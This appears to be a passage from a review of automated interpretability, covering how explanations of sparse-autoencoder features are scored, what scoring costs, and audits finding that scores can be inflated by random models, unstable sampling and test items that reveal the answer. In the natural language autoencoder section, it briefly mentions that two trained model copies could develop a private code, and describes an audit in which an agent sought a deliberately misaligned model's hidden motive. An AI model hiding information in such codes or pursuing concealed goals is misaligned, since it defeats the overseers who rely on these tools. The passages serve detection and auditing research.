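Here $z$ is the explanation, $i$ is text generated with the intervention and $g$ is text generated without it. A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look clear, because the model then produces the same few tokens whatever the prompt. The researchers therefore compared features only at equal strength, measured by how far the intervention shifted the model's next-token predictions. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. A low score on the other tests may therefore mean that the explainer looked at what activates the feature instead of how the feature affects the output.

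### Costs and results

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at 2024 prices:

| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The all-at-once price for Claude is hypothetical because users cannot get the probabilities it requires. Embedding scoring costs about $50. At the Llama prices, scoring the 34 million features of Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder would cost about $200,000 with detection and $6.4 million with token-by-token simulation.

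Writing the explanations costs much less. Paulo and colleagues estimate $200 per million features, which looks low because the 40 excerpts alone contain 1,280 tokens. At the price per token implied by the table, processing those excerpts would cost more than $400 per million features. Even then, detection would cost over ten times as much as writing the explanations.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and agree with human judgment about as well. People rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. With 81 explanations, fuzzing's lead over simulation could easily be due to chance. The ratings also measure only whether an explanation fits a given text, so people could rate an overly broad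 explanation highly too.

Human explanations of 100 features scored almost the same as Llama's on fuzzing (0.75 against 0.76) and detection (0.74 for both). On simulation, however, the human explanations had a median score of 0.36, against 0.29 for Llama's. Fuzzing and detection are easier tests, and their scores may be less useful for distinguishing good explanations from very good ones.

Paulo and colleagues also tested the 2023 practice of showing the explainer only the strongest examples. The median fuzzing score was 0.73 with this method, compared with 0.76 when examples were drawn at random from all activations. For individual features, the difference could be large in either direction. For one feature, the strongest examples produced an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. Random examples showed that the feature also fired on "buff"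 and "Buffy", and the resulting explanation scored 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and the explanation scored 0.89, while random examples led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. Explanations from top examples tended to be better at rejecting non-activating text but missed more of the weak activations, which a scoring set made up of top examples would not reveal.

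The comparison between features and neurons was much less close:

| What the explainer described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token, which favored the neurons. Even so, Llama's neurons scored no better than the features of an untrained autoencoder. This seems to conflict with the good scores Choi and colleagues got for neurons in the chat version of the same model. But Choi and colleagues scored mostly on the excerpts with the strongest activations, whereas Paulo and colleagues sampled evenly from weak to strong. A neuron's strongest activations may be much easier to describe than its weak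 ones.

### Neuronpedia

Paulo and colleagues released their explanations through Neuronpedia, a website that grew out of the 2023 paper. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, the engineer Johnny Lin (2025) writes that he started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He used OpenAI's data and code, and William Saunders, one of the 2023 paper's ten authors, advised him informally. The site soon became a game in which players guessed what a neuron responds to and a language model scored their guesses. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

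Lin had hoped to use the players' explanations to train better explainers, but decided that the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, directed by the researcher Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia dropped the game and became a platform for interpretability researchers. It released its code as open source on March 31, 2025, along with four terabytes of data on 11 models, including more than 50 million explanations. As of 2026, Neuronpedia lists about 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and hosts more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by the text of their explanations or by running a passage through a model to see which ones activate.

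Neuronpedia still uses the 2023 method. Its *oai_token-act-pair* explanations use OpenAI's original prompts, with newer models as the explainer. In June 2025, the Neuronpedia team added a method for features that anticipate the next word. For one feature, the older method gave the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer. The new method also lists the tokens that come right after the strongest activations. These were all "8", and the new label was "say 8".

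Neuronpedia scores explanations with EleutherAI's fuzzing method. Its *eleuther_fuzz* setting uses the same mix of 200 passages as Paulo and colleagues, with random tokens marked in the non-activating ones. The score is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects, so a scorer that accepts every passage gets 0.5.

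### Explanation scores as a benchmark

Researchers also use the average explanation score to grade whole autoencoders. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, including a detection score modelled on EleutherAI's, how well an autoencoder preserves the model's predictions, and whether single features match known concepts. Lin and Bloom co-wrote the paper, and Neuronpedia hosts the results.

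Karvonen and colleagues note that explanation scores often fail to distinguish one autoencoder design from another. Some faults also barely affect the scores. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fire on only 95% of such words, because more specific features fire on the rest instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since it is smaller when one feature is active than when two are. Few random passages would contain the missed words, so the explanation "words starting with S" could still score well. SAEBench has a separate measure for this problem.

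A low explanation score is also ambiguous, because either the feature or the explainer may be the cause. Later work from EleutherAI, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoids this ambiguity by testing features without writing explanations. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) instead removes the language model judge and uses a test built on pairs of contrasting stories. Its results had a rank correlation of over 0.7 with SAEBench's.

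### Models that explain themselves

Using the subject model as the explainer also saves money. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2B a prompt asking for the meaning of the word "X". They replaced the model's activations at "X" in an early layer with the feature's direction, multiplied by a constant. The model then completed the definition as if the feature were a word. This method requires no activating examples and no larger model.

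If the constant is too small, the definitions contradict each other, and if it is too large, they become generic. The researchers generated 32 explanations per feature using different values of the constant and chose among them partly by how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer.

*Self-explaining SAE features* compared its explanations with Neuronpedia's labels and checked 100 features for which a language model had found that the two disagreed. By a strict standard, only the self-explanation was right for 20 features, and only Neuronpedia's label was right for 21. A looser standard, which accepted a word's general meaning in place of the word itself, changed these counts to 33 and 9. Neuronpedia's labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 had written them from a handful of examples. Self-explanation also struggles with spelling. For a feature that fires on words starting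 with "Char", the model produced definitions such as "a give or gift", apparently from "charity".

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning produced much better descriptions of features than prompting alone. It also reports that models explained their own features better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable.

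### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that produces text directly from a model's activations, without a sparse autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the subject model. The *verbalizer* takes a layer's activations at one token and describes them in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* is trained to rebuild the activations from that text alone.

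Two of the 2023 authors, Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, worked on the project, and the check resembles theirs: one model explains and another makes predictions from the explanation. However, a 2023 explanation describes one neuron across many texts, while the verbalizer describes a whole layer at a single moment. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

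where $h$ is the true activation vector, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average vector. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Both copies first learned from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with reconstruction as the goal, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score is also the training target, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

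Reconstruction tests the text as a whole, so a text can pass with several invented details in it. The texts contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and the rate stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer's text named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

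There is better evidence that the texts are useful for finding things to investigate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing that model's training data. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% with other tools.

The method takes too much compute to be an easy replacement for feature labels. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Once trained, though, a verbalizer can label features with little extra compute. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave one the directions of sparse autoencoder features and got passable explanations for some of them, though they could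 not say why this worked.

They also added three new scores to Neuronpedia. The one closest to the 2023 idea passes an existing label to the reconstructor and compares the output vector with the feature's direction, but it almost always gave very low scores. The other two compare the label with the verbalizer's text and worked somewhat better. These two scores measure whether two explanations agree, which is a weaker test than predicting when the feature fires.

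## What audits of the scores have found

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that neurons often failed to fire on text that fitted a high-scoring explanation. Researchers have since moved from neurons to features and adopted scores that take less compute. Audits published in 2025 and 2026 found that a high score can still mislead, because several things other than a good explanation can raise it.

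### Models that have learned nothing

A score that measures how well someone understands what a model has learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations, mostly by fuzzing.

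They made three random versions of each model. In the first, they redrew every weight matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input. The third used Pythia's published weights from before training began. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never produced the same input twice.

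For the largest model, the fuzzing results of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The detection results were similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained version. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not change the pattern.

EleutherAI had earlier tested the opposite case, an untrained autoencoder on a trained model, and the features scored close to chance. So a high score suggests that the autoencoder has found some regularity, but that regularity may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned.

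Bricken and colleagues had drawn a more reassuring conclusion from a similar control in 2023. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as LaTeX and code, and the researchers could not make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

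Both findings can be true because an average score mixes two kinds of features. In Anthropic's automated test, the shuffled model's single-token features scored very high because they are trivial to describe. Its other features scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons, well below the corresponding features of the original model. For example, if 60% of a random model's features were single-token features scoring 0.90 and the rest scored 0.55, the average would be 0.76. A trained model in which 20% scored 0.90 and the rest scored 0.725 would have the same average, even though far more of its features would respond to something beyond a single token.

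Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's paper as a case where the scores separated random from trained models. This holds for the test in which Claude predicted a feature's effect on the output, where the shuffled model's features scored at chance. But the median activation score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one.

Heap and colleagues found signs of the same mixture in larger models. For each feature, they calculated what share $p_v$ of its total activation fell on each token $v$ in its strongest examples, and took the entropy of these shares:

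$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. It rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. One feature of a random Pythia-6.9B fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". In the random models, features with higher entropy usually had lower scores. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

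Part of the reason may be that random weights preserve the sparse structure of language. If an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions out of many, it has the form $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx=(WD)z$. The directions have changed but the same few are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. A transformer does more than multiply matrices, though. Heap and colleagues tested the idea only on small artificial networks and word vectors, and did not settle the cause.

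They also studied only one family of models, with one explainer. They object to using the average score as evidence that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but they do not argue that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

### Changing the set-up

Researchers also use these scores to compare autoencoders, which works only if the choice of autoencoder affects the score more than incidental choices do. Earlier studies had varied the examples, the prompt or the size of the explainer, but none had compared the combined effect of such choices with the effect of the autoencoder's design. In July 2026, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues at ETH Zürich made that comparison in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). The paper also surveys how researchers evaluate autoencoders. The survey gives no counts, but it describes the loop of explaining and scoring as the main basis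 for judging whether features are interpretable, and traces that loop from the 2023 neuron paper through Anthropic's work on features to SAEBench.

The experiments used Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with up to about 270 features per condition. Van der Ben and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

- the text collection (a mixed web corpus called the Pile, a cleaned web corpus called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
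- the random draw of ten texts from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original or one of three paraphrases)

They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance measures how much features differ from one another, and the second how much the same feature's score changes between runs. If every feature got the same score each time, the coefficient would be 1. At 0, a feature's score on one run would give no information about its score on the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when there is no consistency at all. By the usual convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 are good. The table gives Pythia first and Apertus second:

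| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall, but even it was unreliable across draws. Fuzzing scores were unreliable in every comparison, even when only the wording changed. Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, since a feature can behave differently on code and on Wikipedia, but the scores also disagreed between the two web collections.

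The draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, and the autoencoder's design accounted for less than 7%. The paper's appendix instead gives these figures as 50% and 2%. One feature's explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, was almost the same on all five draws. The feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

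The effect of the draw looks suspiciously large, however. Five random draws should give nearly the same average over 239 features. The average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Chance is unlikely to explain such similar variation in two separate models. Each draw probably affected all features in the same way, for example by taking texts from the same ranks among the top 100. The printed simulation prompt also specifies one number per text, whereas the 2023 method predicts one per token.

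The ranking of the features also changed between draws, which would not have happened if every score had shifted equally. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another no more than two random lists would. Using a single draw to pick the most interpretable features would therefore have been almost the same as picking at random, at least with this set-up.

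The verdict on fuzzing seems to contradict EleutherAI's result, in which fuzzing agreed with human ratings at least as well as any other score. But fuzzing barely beat guessing in the ETH experiments, with averages between 0.51 and 0.57 where guessing gives 0.5. EleutherAI's features averaged 0.76 to 0.81. The ETH scores for individual features also move in steps of 0.05, which suggests that each is based on only about 20 judgments. When nearly every feature scores close to 0.5, one changed judgment can reorder them, so the coefficient will be low however good the test is. The ETH result is therefore good evidence against fuzzing with so few passages, but weaker evidence against EleutherAI's version, which used 200.

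Van der Ben and colleagues used one scorer and one layer per model. The scorer also wrote the paraphrases, which may make simulation and detection look less sensitive to wording than they are. The study tested whether the scores are repeatable, but not whether they measure what they are meant to.

### Test items that reveal the answer

A scorer could also get the right answer from how the test was built, without using the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in public data, starting with 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small.

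In these runs, each activating passage is a 17-token window cut around the feature's strongest activation. The strongest token is therefore in the middle (ninth) position in 91% of cases, and the pipeline marks it. In the non-activating passages, the pipeline marks a sample of tokens that almost never includes the middle one. Chen tried the rule "answer yes if the ninth token is marked". It reached a balanced accuracy (Neuronpedia's fuzzing score) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

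The number of marked tokens also indicates whether a passage is an activating one. In activating passages, the pipeline marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the maximum, an average of 1.9 tokens. In non-activating passages, it marks 3.6 tokens, a number based on the average count of all active tokens, however weak. A rule based only on the number of marked tokens scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and guessed which version had produced them. If the marks in the non-activating passages were actually at random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. The count rule does not depend on the positions, so its result is more reliable.

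Newer pipelines have different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's runs for a Gemma model use longer windows in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the middle token helps little, but a rule that counts marks still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. That comparison covers only 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of EleutherAI's delphi always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and a rule using that position scored 0.978. Chen also found that delphi reuses a random seed, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 activating test passages for each feature. SAEBench does not have the marking problem because its detection test uses unmarked passages.

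#### The order of OpenAI's excerpts

OpenAI's 2023 data allows a different shortcut, because the scoring set for each neuron lists the five most strongly activating excerpts before the random ones. On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every other token. This rule averaged a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

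Such a crude rule can do this well because the top-and-random mix makes the excerpts so different from one another. Suppose that a neuron fires equally strongly on six of the 64 tokens in each of five excerpts and never in the other five. The rule then scores $\sqrt{30/610}\approx 0.22$, although it contains no information about which tokens activate the neuron. More generally, a simulation score splits into two parts:

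$$r=c_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)}+c_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $c_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $c_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The quantity $B$ is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the simulated activations. For a rule that predicts one constant value per excerpt, the first part of the formula is zero and the score cannot exceed $\sqrt{B}$. On OpenAI's data, $\sqrt{B}$ averaged 0.288, so a rule that predicted each excerpt's average activation perfectly would score higher than GPT-4 without any information about individual tokens.

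Chen also ran the test with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. Under the same split, about 0.027 of that lead came from the between-excerpt part of the score, and only 0.010 from better predictions of which tokens within an excerpt activate the neuron.

#### Whether the scorers used the shortcuts

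GPT-4 could not have used the order of OpenAI's excerpts, because the simulator was not given that order. Chen also chose that rule after examining the data. The rule's success shows how much a score can depend on the choice of excerpts, but it does not show that GPT-4 failed to use the explanations.

The language models in the fuzzing runs did see the marks. Chen checked whether they relied on the middle token by looking at passages where that token would give the wrong answer. Each of three scorers had only 16 such passages. The scorers correctly accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages and rejected all five non-activating ones, so they showed no sign of relying on the middle token. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, since they tended to do better on features where counting marks also worked well.

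Chen then tested whether explanations still help without the position shortcut. For 49 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random offsets. Jev's simulation score was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among the features. Llama 3.1 8B, using a version of the 2023 simulation method, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Always predicting activity at one position scored at most 0.015. The real explanations therefore carry information about when features fire.

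Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's windows, at 0.478, but those windows are also shorter and contain a different mix of text. The features ranked similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.73). Chen found no proof that the shortcut had misordered features, but a test with one scorer and 49 features could easily miss a partial reordering.

The risk is greater when someone trains a scorer on such data. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's windows to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on features left out of its training data, compared with 0.438 for the same model trained without explanations. On the ordinary web text, the score of the model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193.

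### Baselines, repeated draws and tests without explanations

Chen mainly proposes publishing the best explanation-free rule beside every score. A score would count as evidence for an explanation only if it beats that rule on the same items and shuffling the explanations lowers it to the rule's level or below. Heap and colleagues recommend a further baseline, a model with random weights. This guards against a different mistake, since an explanation such as "fires on the word Stark" could beat every rule about token positions and still describe a model that has learned nothing.

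Other proposals concern how researchers build the tests. Chen recommends cutting passages at random offsets and reporting the correlation within excerpts separately. For fuzzing, each non-activating passage could copy its pattern of marks from a random activating passage. Chen proved that this removes the advantage of any rule based only on the position or number of marks, but did not build or test such a set.

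To deal with unstable scores, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation with several random draws. They advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Their reporting checklist covers the text collection, the number of activating examples and how researchers selected them, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. But repeated draws would not have exposed the marking shortcuts, because a shortcut can raise the score by the same amount every time.

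In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI drop the written explanation. They call a feature interpretable if a person who has seen examples can tell activating text from other text, whether or not anyone can put the pattern into words. In their *intruder detection* test, a person or a language model sees five passages with marked tokens, four of which activate the feature, and must find the one that does not. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

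The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features and averaged 64%. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. That is higher than the agreement EleutherAI had found for fuzzing, but the people and the language models in that earlier study did different tasks. Accuracy was lower for weak activations, though still well above chance.

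They also proposed a variant of embedding scoring that uses activating examples in place of the explanation. It requires less computation than intruder detection, but existing embedding models did it poorly, so the researchers had to fine-tune one.

Intruder detection removes variation caused by the explainer and its wording. It does not solve the problem of random models, because the intruder is easy to spot when a feature fires only on "Stark". The "stop" problem also remains, because the intruder comes from text that activates some other feature. In a test of the "don't stop" neuron, it would rarely be a sentence about a bus stop.
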